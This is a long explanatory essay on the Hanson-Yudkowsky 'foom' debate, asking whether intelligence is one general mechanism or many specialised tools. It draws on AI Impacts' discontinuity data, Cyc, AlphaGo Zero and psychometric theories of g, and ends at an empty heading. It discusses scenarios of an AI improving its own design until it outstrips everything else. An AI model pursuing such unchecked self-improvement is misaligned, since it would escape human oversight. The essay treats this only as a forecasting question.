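# One General Architecture or Many Specialised Tools: What the Structure of Intelligence Implies for Sudden Jumps in AI

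## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about the shape of its progress as well as the timing. Some expect AI systems to keep improving roughly along their past trend, even if that trend is steep. Others expect a sudden jump, in which one system is far more capable than any before it. Such a jump would leave little time to test the system or write rules for it, and it could give a single company or government a lead that nobody else could close.

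Much of the disagreement about sudden jumps in AI comes from a disagreement about how intelligence is structured. If intelligence is mostly one mechanism, a single insight might be enough to build it, whereas a large collection of specialised parts and learned skills would seemingly have to be built piece by piece. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this in 2008, in the blog exchange that became the ebook *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), and forecasters have used both lines of reasoning since.

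### Composition, discovery, arrival

Both forecasts make the same three kinds of claim. The composition claim is about what intelligence consists of. The discovery claim is about how much AI builders have to find out before they can build intelligence. The arrival claim is about whether capability comes in a sudden jump or accumulates gradually.

| | Single-core view | Many-tools view |
|---|---|---|
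| Composition | One general mechanism does most of the work | A large set of specialised mechanisms and skills does the work |
| Discovery | Builders lack a few insights, perhaps one | Builders need a great many, most of them small |
| Arrival | Capability jumps when someone finds the missing insight | Capability builds up as the pieces come in |

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives an unusually complete version of the single-core chain in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). Byrnes starts from the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and describes it as more or less one learning algorithm that nobody yet understands, laid out in about 100 million repeating units. Byrnes then guesses that very little research, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years, separates the first impressive brain-like AI from one that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every domain. On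 that guess, the change would take at most two years and might happen within a single training run. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* makes a starker version of the composition claim, that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. The essay also forecasts a "sharp discontinuity in capabilities" at the point of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.

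Hanson makes the many-tools argument in *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011). He grants that superintelligent machines will exist and expects their abilities to come mainly from an enormous amount of knowledge and from computing power. He adds that, according to research on innovation, most value comes from many small improvements, and that very broad improvements are rare and depend on many small supporting ones. He concludes that one team is quite unlikely to find a design that takes it from nowhere to world domination within a few weeks.

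A person can accept one of these claims without accepting the next. In the discussion under *Foom & Doom 1*, one commenter agreed that large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots, have a fairly simple core that a thirty-page guide could convey. Getting them to their present level still took many years of research. Another participant used a steam engine to describe the reverse case, in which something with many parts can start working all at once. Someone who copies a modern engine part by part may find that it does not run until the last part goes in.

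### How to measure a jump

*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* is a survey of arguments by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI. It defines a sudden jump, or discontinuity, as a particular advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what its past trend would predict. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years that progress at the old rate would have taken to produce the same gain.

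A small calculation from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last revised substantially in 2020, shows the method. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and 5 years have in fact gone by, so the discontinuity is 95 years:

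(800 − 600) ÷ 2 − 5 = 95

When the past trend is exponential, the same sum works on the logarithms of the values.

Chess programs provide a real example. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by playing them against one another. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds one notable discontinuity in these ratings between 1984 and 2018, a jump in 2008 worth four years of progress. An earlier AI Impacts estimate put the discontinuity in 2007 and at a little over five years. Part of the jump came from faster hardware rather than better programming, because the association moved some programs to a much faster computer at about the time a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. The example still shows what a small discontinuity looks like, and how much its measured size depends on what else changed that year.

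In its survey of arguments, AI Impacts describes jumps of more than about ten years of progress as rare on measures that people naturally care about, and it had verified only about five when it wrote that. It also considered reasons to expect a jump in AI in particular, including the possibility that intelligence is "one algorithm", and found none of them convincing.

The later investigation found more jumps than the survey had suggested. AI Impacts examined 38 trends, from ship size to superconductors, and found at least one jump of more than ten years in 20 of them. Those trends contained 88 such jumps, but the researchers judged fewer than a quarter to be clear breaks from the past trend. For the rest, the earlier data were too noisy or sparse to establish the trend clearly. The investigation found only ten events that clearly put some measure more than a century ahead of its trend, among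 them the first transatlantic telegraph in 1858 and the first nuclear weapons in 1945. The researchers also looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the counts give at best a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in technology generally. Grace (2020), reporting the results, concluded that discontinuities were "more common than I thought previously (though still not that common)".

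Grace found that clear jumps of more than a century occurred at an average rate of about 0.1% per trend per year, or roughly a 1% chance in any given decade. Yet these jumps accounted for about 14% of all the progress in an average trend. The yearly rate helps estimate whether a measure will jump soon, while the share of progress helps estimate whether a particular milestone, such as AI that matches human researchers, will fall inside a jump. For such a milestone, a large discontinuity is unlikely but not extraordinary. The bias towards promising trends affects both figures. The only two AI trends in the set, chess and image recognition, had no jump of more than ten years.

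Whether a jump appears also depends on what is measured. Sixteen of the 38 trends tracked what Grace calls product features, such as the size of ships, which are desirable but not the whole point of the product. These averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, against 0.7 for the other 22. A large jump in one measure may also bring only a narrow improvement. The 1858 telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. A claim that AI will jump is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the measure, such as a test score, the money that AI systems earn, or the share of research they can do unaided.

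### Fast progress without a jump

In ordinary speech, "sudden" can mean either a break from the trend or a very steep trend. If a measure has doubled every six months for ten years and then doubles once more, the last doubling may transform an industry, but it is a discontinuity of zero years because it follows the trend. A modest gain in a field that has barely moved for centuries can be an enormous discontinuity. Before 1945, explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half as effective as TNT, by weight, to twice as effective, so a fourfold jump would have counted as about a thousand years of progress.

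Whether an advance counts as a discontinuity also depends on which curve a forecaster fits to past data. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Against an exponential trend in ship size, it came about 400 years early. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, along a curve that steepened towards a vertical line in the late 1860s, and against that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early. Someone who already expects AI progress to accelerate will count fewer discontinuities in the same data than someone who expects a steady rate.

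Discontinuities and sharp changes in the speed of progress tend to occur together. In Grace's quick count, 15 of the 38 trends changed speed sharply at some point, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. A jump may therefore be a sign of more fast progress to come, though Grace warns that the pattern needs checking before anyone relies on it.

Foom is a still narrower idea. In a passage that *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reproduces, Yudkowsky uses the word for a local rise in capability that takes weeks or hours and leaves one AI far smarter than anything else around. In principle, this could happen without a discontinuity at any single step. An AI that improves its own design might speed up a little with each round until the rounds came very quickly. AI Impacts does not call this a discontinuity in the strict sense, although it would feel like one to onlookers.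 A discontinuity can also happen without foom, for instance if a research group published a powerful new method and every competitor had copied it by the following month.

### Architecture, content and insight

The discovery claim depends on what exactly builders are missing, which the literature describes using the terms architecture, content and insight. In a chess program, for example, the architecture is the general design, which is to look several moves ahead, score the resulting positions, and choose the move that leads to the best of them. The content is the particular knowledge the program holds, such as a library of openings or the rule that a rook is worth about five pawns. An insight is a discovery about how to build such programs better. One famous insight was that a program can stop examining a move as soon as it finds a reply that refutes it. This changed the architecture and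 strengthened play in every kind of position, whereas adding an opening to the library helps only in games that reach it.

Hanson's own definition fits the example. According to Issawiki's *Architecture*, a page of notes on the debate, he defines content as the small modular features of a system, which a builder can add or swap without disturbing the rest, and architecture as its most important and least modular features. In practice the line is blurry, since a way of storing data that suits only one task could count as either.

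Learning further blurs the distinction between architecture and content. Suppose a chess program starts with only the rules and works out its openings by playing against itself. Its designers supplied almost no content, yet the finished program contains a lot of it. Issawiki addresses this by separating the top-level algorithm, which people write, from what that algorithm discovers. This clarifies the dispute, because even if a capable mind needs a huge amount of content, the many-tools forecast follows only if there is also no general method for acquiring it. Hanson doubts that a good design plus raw data would be enough. He answers the obvious counterexample of human babies by noting that they inherit a lot of guidance about what to attend to and then receive years of teaching.

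### Three things that can be unified or divided

"Intelligence is one thing" can be a claim about a learning procedure, about the finished mind it produces, or about the pattern of differences between individuals. A thought experiment shows how these three meanings differ.

Suppose we train each of a hundred copies of one learning program to play chess, translate French and recognise faces. Every copy learns by the same procedure, so in that respect the system is as unified as it could be. But if training leaves each copy with three separate sets of skills, so that an engineer could delete the chess and leave the French untouched, the finished mind is divided. If we give some copies more training time on all three tasks, they will do better at everything. Scores on the three tasks will then rise and fall together across the hundred copies, and a statistician will find that a single factor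 accounts for most of the differences. That factor is real, but it reflects how much training each copy received and doesn't correspond to any part of a copy.

Changing the training schedule can remove the factor, even when the learning procedure stays the same. If every copy trains for the same total time, but the split among tasks differs from copy to copy, the copies that are strong at chess will tend to be weak at French or faces.

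Byrnes and Hanson disagree less than they appear to, because they are describing different things. Byrnes's claim that the cortex is uniform is about the learning procedure, and he says that AGI would be a matter of being able to work things out rather than already knowing them. Hanson's vast stock of content is a description of the finished mind. Both could be right, since one simple procedure could produce a mind with a great deal of specialised knowledge. They would still disagree about how hard that procedure is to find and how long it takes to acquire the knowledge.

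The best-known evidence for unity in human intelligence concerns differences between people. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call this finding the positive manifold and summarise it with a statistical factor called *g*, for general intelligence. *Why g Is Not an Adaptation* (Borsboom and Dolan, 2006) argues that it is a category mistake to treat *g* as a mechanism inside each person's head. The paper compares *g* to birth weight. Differences in birth weight may help to cause differences in health, athletic ability and chances of survival, and a statistician who could not weigh babies might infer birth weight from those outcomes, much as psychologists infer *g* from test scores. Yet birth weight is not a mechanism at work inside the adult the way a heart is. A physician could discover the heart by examining one person. The paper quotes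 the psychologist Arthur Jensen, a leading theorist of *g*, to the effect that nobody could have discovered *g* this way, because it exists only as a pattern across many people.

The two research traditions behind the debate have mostly studied different things. According to Penke, Borsboom and colleagues, evolutionary psychologists look for what all humans share, while differential psychologists look at how people vary around it. Even if everyone's mind had the same modular design, there could still be a strong *g* if something like general health affected all the modules at once. Borsboom and Dolan's argument leaves open whether people have a general core, but it means that anyone who wants to infer one from *g*, and then use it to forecast AI, needs separate evidence about how an individual mind works.

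## How Yudkowsky and Hanson made the structure of the mind a forecasting question

Hanson and Yudkowsky began their debate about AI in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias, where both were writing. Hanson opened it by asking readers to imagine a company called UberTool, whose products all help to improve one another. UberTool keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team gave the first public demonstration of the mouse, together with hypertext and video conferencing, but within a few years it had lost most of its funding and dispersed. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson concludes that most tools need thousands of small insights from a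 large community of builders and users, as well as a few key ones, and he sees no reason to expect more from a small AI team.

Yudkowsky replied that improving tools, or even inventing science, leaves the brain as it was. An AI that redesigned its own way of thinking would be improving the designer too. He explained the difference with a bond. If the owner spends the interest each year, the total return *y* grows in a straight line. If the owner reinvests it, the return grows in proportion to what has already built up:

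y = mt becomes dy/dt = my, which gives y = e^(mt)

Here *t* is time and *m* is a constant rate. Yudkowsky used these equations to argue that past trends are a poor guide once a process's output feeds back into it, though he thought they were too simple to describe a self-improving AI. He expected such an AI either to run out of improvements early or to improve very rapidly, and thought steady progress in between would require an unlikely coincidence.

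Which of these happens depends on how many improvements there are to find and how much each one helps. That is a question about what thinking consists of, and by 2011 the dispute centred on it.

### The 2011 debate

The two men debated that year at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, whether the first movers in an "intelligence explosion" would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the pioneers of farming and industry had. The audience favoured Yudkowsky 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson 33 to 32 after it, with many more people undecided. Hanson made little of the win because he thought contrarians usually win such debates.

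Afterwards, in *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson wrote that the key issue was how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are, as opposed to insights into thinking about particular topics. He reasoned that foom requires many such insights, and that ordinary people must be unable to use them without a rebuilt brain. In this scenario, one team finds an insight and builds it into an AI, which then finds the next insight faster than all the other teams together. The cycle repeats until the AI learns so well that it goes from knowing almost nothing to knowing more than the rest of the world within a few weeks.

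Hanson excluded fast chips and editable code from the question because every competing team would have them. Yudkowsky had relied on both. He said that a processor runs at about two billion cycles a second and a neuron at about two hundred, and that an AI could experiment on its own mental processes and keep whatever worked. He thought the first AI that really worked would have these advantages before any other team's AI did.

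Yudkowsky guessed that researchers needed about ten more deep insights to build a mind, and that one or two might be enough to put a single project ahead of the world. Hanson said that the brain contains millions of algorithms and compared it to New York. He argued that nobody could draw everyone out of New York by building a city with a better street plan in the desert, because a good city depends on thousands of small things. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was more like a car, a machine with a design and a function.

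### Six reasons to expect large insights

Hanson's summary lists six reasons that Yudkowsky gave for thinking that powerful insights remain undiscovered, with a reply to each.

| Yudkowsky's reason, as Hanson lists it | Hanson's reply |
|---|---|
| Human mental abilities share a strong common factor | Other causes could explain the correlation, such as clever people marrying each other |
| People make many specific errors in reasoning | Every mind trades accuracy for speed and cost, and the errors may do little harm in real choices |
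| Humans completely dominated chimpanzees | Humans accumulated knowledge through culture |
| Chimpanzees cannot work as scientists | Nor can people with low IQs, who lack no known piece of architecture, and most animals refuse to take orders |
| The invention of science sped up many fields | Science needed enough people in contact with one another, and no change to the brain |
| AGI researchers focus on architecture and share little content | Most AI researchers collect small insights, and academia discourages the large projects that would combine them |

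Yudkowsky raised all six points, though not always with the weight or purpose that the list implies. The common factor, *g*, comes first in the list, but he called it "pretty weak evidence" in his closing statement.

Yudkowsky's example of faulty reasoning was the Wason selection task. People see four cards and must decide which to turn over to check a rule, such as one that every even-numbered card has a vowel on its back. The right choice is the even number and the consonant, and most people get it wrong. He concluded that the brain is badly designed and that much better designs must be possible. That inference is fair, but it leaves open whether the improvements would come from one change or thousands.

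Yudkowsky argued that the five million years since humans and chimpanzees diverged were too short for evolution to build much new machinery, and that the two species' brains have almost the same areas. He concluded that a small change in design must have made an enormous difference. Hanson agreed that something important had changed, but objected that foom requires more changes with effects that large still to be found, and that one past example cannot show how many are left.

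Yudkowsky used science as an example of what he called a master trick, a method that generates knowledge in one field after another. He said Hanson's argument depended on there being no such trick for producing content. Hanson replied that inventions such as locomotives had improved through many small steps. Yudkowsky expected small steps too, but only after a few very large ones.

The sixth item fits the list worst, because it concerns who would benefit from a big insight and provides almost no evidence about whether one exists. Yudkowsky had observed that AI projects, unlike firms in a modern economy, mostly wrote their own code and used little of one another's. He argued from this that an advance would stay with the team that made it.

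### Hanson's reasons for doubt, and the case of Eurisko

Hanson gave five reasons for thinking that powerful architectural insights are rare. One was that research on innovation attributes most of the value to many small improvements. Another was that whatever first set humans apart did not immediately increase the population they could support, but made it grow faster, and farming and industry did the same. He inferred that all three changes were better ways of spreading innovations. This evidence is suggestive at most, because there are only three events and no agreement about what caused them.

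Hanson's other reasons came from AI research, where he had worked for nine years. He reported that the field's older researchers saw most new architectures as rearrangements of old ones. He also thought most successes came when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power, or when a team combined many small contributions. His example was Watson, the IBM program that had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

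His remaining reason was Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. It worked by rules of thumb, which it could also apply to improving the rules themselves. This succeeded for a while, but then the program found few further improvements.

Both men admired Eurisko but drew different conclusions from its failure. Lenat decided that it had stalled because it knew too little, so he founded Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand until the system knew enough to read and learn for itself. Hanson found this reasonable. Yudkowsky thought that Eurisko had been far too weak at improving itself to keep going, and that Cyc's knowledge was fake. His test was to replace every English word in the database with a meaningless label and see what the program could still do. He said that a chess program would play exactly as before, but Cyc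 would know only a little simple mathematics. Hanson objected that the same treatment would ruin a person's ability to hold a conversation.

By 2011 Cyc had a huge database and still did not learn quickly. Yudkowsky counted this against the content theory. Hanson answered that Cyc might need more content, or might have the wrong content or format. He could be right, but his answer makes the theory hard to test because nobody had said in advance how much content would be enough.

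Hanson conceded one route to a sudden jump, whole-brain emulation, in which engineers would scan a human brain and run a copy of it on a computer. The copy would do nothing useful while it was only almost right, then work as well as a person once it was right. If computing were cheap by then, the first team to succeed could run a great many copies, though Hanson thought this timing unlikely. The jump would come from transferring an enormous amount of detail at once, without requiring a theory of thinking.

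### Irreducible detail

In a later essay, *Irreducible Detail*, Hanson gave his view a more general basis. He argued that some fields have good general theories, and that those theories imply that plenty of detail will stay out of reach. Thermodynamics predicts the broad behaviour of a gas but implies that its exact state is very hard to learn. In finance, an easy way to predict the price of a particular share would be so valuable that few people can have one. Codes can vary so much, and have so many different weaknesses, that no single method could break them all, so codebreakers have to know a lot of specific things. Particular inventions are hard to foresee for much the same reason as share prices. The details of an ecosystem fit one another, so a biologist can predict some of them only by already knowing many others.

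Hanson then adds intelligence to the list. He writes that human brains are smart "mainly by containing many powerful not-fully-general modules", and that ordinary software gets smart the same way. If most of the value comes from accumulating many expensive parts, there may be no powerful theory for one project to discover first.

The analogies are less alike than they look. A commenter on the essay noted that some of the systems have a fixed limit on prediction, while others adapt to each new theory and become unpredictable again. Unlike chemistry, which does not change when someone learns it, a share price stops following a pattern once traders exploit it.

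The analogies also don't rule out a general method for acquiring all that detail. Natural selection is a simple process, and it produced all the detail in every ecosystem on Earth. Yudkowsky had made this point at Jane Street, where he described evolution as a single, simple and extremely slow algorithm that had designed the brain.

### Yudkowsky's own many-part mind

Yudkowsky had once described intelligence in terms that sound closer to Hanson's. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), he called it "the complex expression of a complex set of principles". He blamed AI's past failures on "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain everything. He also cited the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who argue that evolution has no special tendency to build simple and general designs.

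Hanson's tools are useful separately, and a mind gets better as it collects more of them. Yudkowsky instead compared his subsystems to organs, since the whole body stops without a heart. He expected builders to begin with a crude version of the complete set, which could then help with its own development.

At Jane Street in 2011, Yudkowsky used some of the same material to make intelligence sound easier to build. In 2002 he had used the cortex's 52 areas on each side to illustrate its complexity. Now he mentioned them while saying that the brain "doesn't really look all that complicated". He also reused the heart, this time as an example of the body having one big organ instead of a hundred little ones. His rough picture of the mind, as a set of major systems that depend on each other, had hardly changed, but he now thought it would be easier to work out than he had in 2002, when he warned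 that the AI problem is always harder and deeper than it looks.

The older work also explains why he put so little weight on *g*. If an eye needed five genes and each occurred independently in 20% of the population, only one person in 3,125 would have a complete eye. Complex machinery therefore has to be nearly universal in a species, and the differences between individuals are a "surface froth" that reveals little about that machinery.

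Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of foom, expected a jump because a moderate number of parts would start working together and then begin to improve themselves, so he did not hold the pure single-core view.

### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that seemed to test the dispute. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had learned the board game Go partly from expert human games, and used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both tasks and learned without human games. It played against itself, searched ahead to find better moves than the network would have picked unaided, and trained the network to pick those moves. After three days it was better than any human, and it became the strongest version yet.

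In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted the program as evidence for his side. He argued that centuries of human Go knowledge were the kind of content that, on Hanson's view, should have prevented rapid gains, yet DeepMind discarded it all and built a better player. The program was also much simpler than its predecessors and did not depend on parts from a wide market of suppliers. In about two years, AI had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than all of them, without any AI redesigning itself. Yudkowsky admitted that he would have lost money betting against such fast progress.

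Yudkowsky accepted that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI, and that Go is a closed world in which a program can generate its own experience. A defender of Hanson's view could therefore argue that the real world contains facts that no amount of self-play will reveal. Yudkowsky wanted that assumption written down so that people could watch for signs that it was false.

Hanson answered that computer science had always produced simple tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a straight line to data. He counted AlphaGo Zero as another such tool, and he had never claimed that there would be no more. He claimed that work as varied as a whole economy needs complicated combinations of tools, in which the details matter more than the overall design. In a separate reply, he compared AlphaGo Zero to one large earthquake, which should barely change anyone's estimate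 of how often large earthquakes occur. Two in a row would impress him more, and he suggested searching citation data for unusually large advances.

Hanson is right that success in one closed game is weak evidence about an economy. But AlphaGo Zero was simpler than the combination of parts it replaced, and in Hanson's account capable systems normally become more complicated. A trend toward simpler systems across many fields would have been strong evidence against him. Later results in games were mixed. DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a video game that hides much of the map from each player, began by learning from recordings of human matches.

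### Keeping score

Readers have since checked whose predictions in the debate held up. Yudkowsky did better than Hanson on Cyc. No leading AI system is built on Cyc's database, and programs that learned from ordinary text now do most of what Lenat hoped Cyc would do.

Hanson's prediction about how easily AIs could share what they learn has held up better than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that even two AIs with the same design would struggle to exchange what they had learned, because their thoughts would in effect be in different languages. Hanson expected designs to converge, as they do in most technologies, and sharing to become easier. Most leading systems now use one design, the transformer, and engineers routinely adapt a trained network to new tasks. But laboratories still train many new models from scratch, and merging two separately trained networks remains difficult.

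The evidence on hardware also supports Hanson. Yudkowsky guessed in 2008 that a desktop computer of the time could run a mind about as smart as a human's, given the right program. Progress has instead relied on vast amounts of computing power. Yudkowsky has since said this is because researchers failed to find better algorithms, an explanation nobody can rule out.

Large language models are the hardest case to score. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo later commented on Yudkowsky's AlphaGo Zero essay that much of it also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models, where a very simple design with a lot of computing power had beaten many specialised programs. Yudkowsky has said that GPT-3 was simpler and more general than even he had argued for.

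Hanson disagreed in *Foom Update*, written when such models were still mostly demonstrations. He granted that architecture substantially influenced their performance, though perhaps no more than in earlier AI. He also noted that the best systems were only a little ahead of the second and third best, and that they did essentially nothing to improve themselves. The last point is weaker now that AI systems do part of the work of AI research.

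Both men can claim to have been partly right about language models, which combine a simple learning procedure with an immense amount of human content. Hanson was right that the content would matter, and AlphaGo Zero proved misleading on that point. But he had backed a project to enter that content by hand. At Jane Street, Yudkowsky had described an AI that would absorb what it needed from the internet, which is closer to what happened, although he imagined the AI would already be intelligent when it started reading.

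Whether a jump is coming remains unsettled. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) weighs Yudkowsky's 2008 arguments, including insight and recursion, against Grace's historical survey. It treats large jumps as rare in fields where people already work hard on improvement, but warns that a big enough paradigm shift could make the past record irrelevant. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports a November conversation in which Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil estimated the chance of an intelligence explosion that would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%, and they agreed that the difference was not huge.

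## The general factor in human intelligence and what could cause it

Psychologists have measured the common factor in human mental abilities, the first reason on Hanson's list, for more than a century. They agree that the pattern exists but still disagree about what produces it, and a general mechanism is only one of several possible causes.

### Spearman's correlations

The English psychologist Charles Spearman described the pattern in *General Intelligence* (1904). He collected schoolchildren's exam results and their teachers' opinions of them, and gave the children simple sensory tests, such as telling apart two nearly identical tones. The table shows his correlations for one boys' preparatory school. A correlation of 1 means two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means one doesn't help predict the other.

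| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

"English" here covers all lessons taught in English, including history and geography. The sample was tiny, and the pitch figures come from just 22 boys who took music lessons.

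All 15 correlations are positive, which is the positive manifold. They also follow an order that Spearman called a hierarchy. Classics correlates more strongly than any other subject with nearly everything else, and music and pitch have the weakest correlations. He explained both features by supposing that every measure depends to some degree on one common factor. In modern notation, with scores in standard units, the model is:

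score = loading × *g* + specific part

Here *g* is a person's level on the common factor, the loading is how strongly the test depends on *g*, and the specific part is whatever affects that test alone. If the specific parts are unrelated to one another, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. For example, loadings of 0.96 for classics and 0.65 for music imply a correlation of 0.62, and Spearman observed 0.63. Six loadings reproduce all 15 of his correlations to within about 0.06.

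The square of a loading is the share of a test's variation that the factor accounts for, or about 42% for music. Spearman's own estimates were mostly higher because he also corrected for errors of measurement, which make correlations look weaker than they are. In a village school, judgements of the children's intelligence correlated with the sensory tests at only 0.38 on average. But the judgements agreed with one another at only 0.55, and the sensory tests at only 0.25. His correction divides the first figure by the square root of the product of the other two:

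0.38 ÷ √(0.55 × 0.25) ≈ 1

Spearman concluded that the factor common to the intellectual measures was identical to the factor common to the sensory tests. He estimated the correlation between the two at 1.01, a sign of how rough the estimate was, since a correlation cannot exceed 1. He was more cautious about what the common factor might be, attributing the correlations to a "fundamental Function (or group of Functions)" and leaving its nature for later research.

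### Shares of variance and layers of ability

A common way to summarise a table of correlations is to calculate its first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of their variation as possible. If there are *k* tests and every pair correlates at *r*, the component's share of the total variation is:

share = (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *k*

The first component of five tests that all correlate at 0.3 captures 44% of the variance. For Spearman's six measures, the share is about 68%. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) reports that *g* typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in modern intelligence tests. These percentages need a baseline, because the formula gives 20% even for five completely unrelated tests.

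A single general factor does not fully explain how test scores correlate. Spearman had already noticed that two Latin papers had something in common that two French papers did not share, and later psychologists found many such clusters. The usual model now has three layers. The bottom layer consists of narrow abilities, such as spelling or rotating a shape in the mind. These group into broad abilities, including fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallised knowledge (what a person has already learned). The broad abilities also correlate with one another, and the factor they share, *g*, is the top layer. The psychologist John Carroll established much of this model in 1993 by reanalysing more than 460 sets of test data.

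The top layer, *g*, depends little on which tests are used to measure it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), which applies the same statistics to AI models, cites research in which the *g* factors from independently built sets of tests correlated above 0.95. A person's *g* also helps predict their schooling, job performance and health. Any explanation of *g* has to account for both findings.

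### One capacity

The simplest explanation of the general factor is that people differ in a single capacity that every test draws on. Spearman later suggested that this capacity was a kind of mental energy. Jensen favoured the speed or efficiency with which the brain processes information, and others have proposed brain size or particular brain networks.

Working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, is one of the better candidates for the cause of *g*. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) puts the average correlation between the two at 0.72, and in some studies they were statistically indistinguishable. But working memory may consist of several processes, so a high correlation with it does not establish that *g* is one thing.

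A single capacity would produce a positive manifold, but researchers have not agreed on which capacity it is. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006) point to ample evidence that several of the candidates matter for intelligence, though none is generally accepted as the single cause of *g*. They call the statistical summary psychometric *g*, and any real cause of it inside people psychological *g*.

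### Thomson's bonds

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that Spearman's correlations could arise without any general capacity. In his model, the mind contains many small, independent elements, which he called bonds. Each test uses a sample of these bonds, and scores on different tests correlate because their samples overlap.

Suppose that there are 1,000 bonds, and that a person's strength on one reveals nothing about their strength on any other. Each test draws at random on 500 of them, and the score is the sum of their strengths. Two such tests will have about 250 bonds in common. Their correlation is the number of shared bonds divided by the number that each test uses:

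250 ÷ 500 = 0.5

If five such tests all correlate at 0.5, the first principal component accounts for this share of the variation:

(1 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 5 = 60%

That is at the top of the range for real intelligence tests, yet the model contains no general mechanism at all.

Thomson's model reproduces Spearman's hierarchy too. If one test uses a proportion *p* of the bonds and another uses a proportion *q*, their correlation is √*p* × √*q*. This is the one-factor model, with the square root of the proportion as the loading. A test that uses 81% of the bonds will have the same correlations with other tests as one with a loading of 0.9 on a general factor. More data of the same kind can't show which model is right, because both predict the same correlations.

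Other evidence might, and van der Maas and colleagues report three objections that Jensen and the psychologist Hans Eysenck raised. First, some very narrow tests have high loadings on *g*, although a narrow test should use few bonds. Second, some tests that look unrelated correlate strongly, such as scanning a picture and scanning a memorised list, while repeating digits forwards and backwards, which look similar, correlate only modestly. Third, brain injuries can ruin one ability and leave others almost untouched, whereas in the example above, an injury that destroyed 100 bonds at random would remove about 50 of the 500 bonds that each test uses.

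These objections are strong against a model in which tests sample bonds completely at random. They are weaker if the bonds form groups, because an injury could then destroy one group and spare the rest. Thomson's original model had two other weaknesses. He never identified the bonds with any known mental process, and the model did not account for the broad abilities in the middle layer.

### Overlapping processes

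Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway tried to repair both faults in 2016 with process overlap theory. They divide mental processes into executive ones, which direct attention and keep a goal in mind, and specialised ones, which handle material such as words or shapes. Tests of all kinds draw on executive processes, but no single process is necessary for every question. People's scores correlate because different tests use overlapping sets of executive processes.

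The theory also treats weak executive processes as a bottleneck. A person may make up for one weak verbal process with another, but verbal skill can't make up for a failure of attention. If someone has a 60% chance of meeting the executive demands of a word puzzle and a 90% chance of meeting its verbal demands, the chance of solving it is 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%. Perfect verbal skill would raise this only to 60%.

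Conway and colleagues tested the idea by simulating 1,000 people, each with 200 uncorrelated mental processes. Fifty of the processes were executive, and the other 150 were divided equally among verbal, spatial and fluid reasoning. A typical verbal or spatial question used about 6 executive and 14 specialised processes, while a typical reasoning question used about 14 executive and 6 specialised ones. The standard layered model, with *g* at the top, fitted the simulated scores well, and reasoning had the strongest link to *g*, as it does in real data. The result shows that a good fit to the standard model doesn't prove that general intelligence exists, though Conway and colleagues don't present it as proof that general intelligence is absent.

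In the simulation by Conway and colleagues, three executive processes each accounted for about 16% of the variation in *g*: inhibition (suppressing an automatic response), updating (refreshing the contents of working memory) and shifting (switching between tasks). The results were less favourable when they reanalysed three real datasets, of 243, 234 and 945 people, the last two of which partly overlapped. Updating strongly predicted *g* in all three, but inhibition and shifting did not predict it in any.

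The paper mainly attributes the result to the tasks, which rarely isolate a single process. That may be right, since many of these tasks come from laboratory experiments and measure differences between people poorly. Still, these data do not yet support the prediction that several independent executive processes each contribute to *g*. Someone who believes in a single capacity could even take the result as favouring working memory.

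### Abilities that help one another grow

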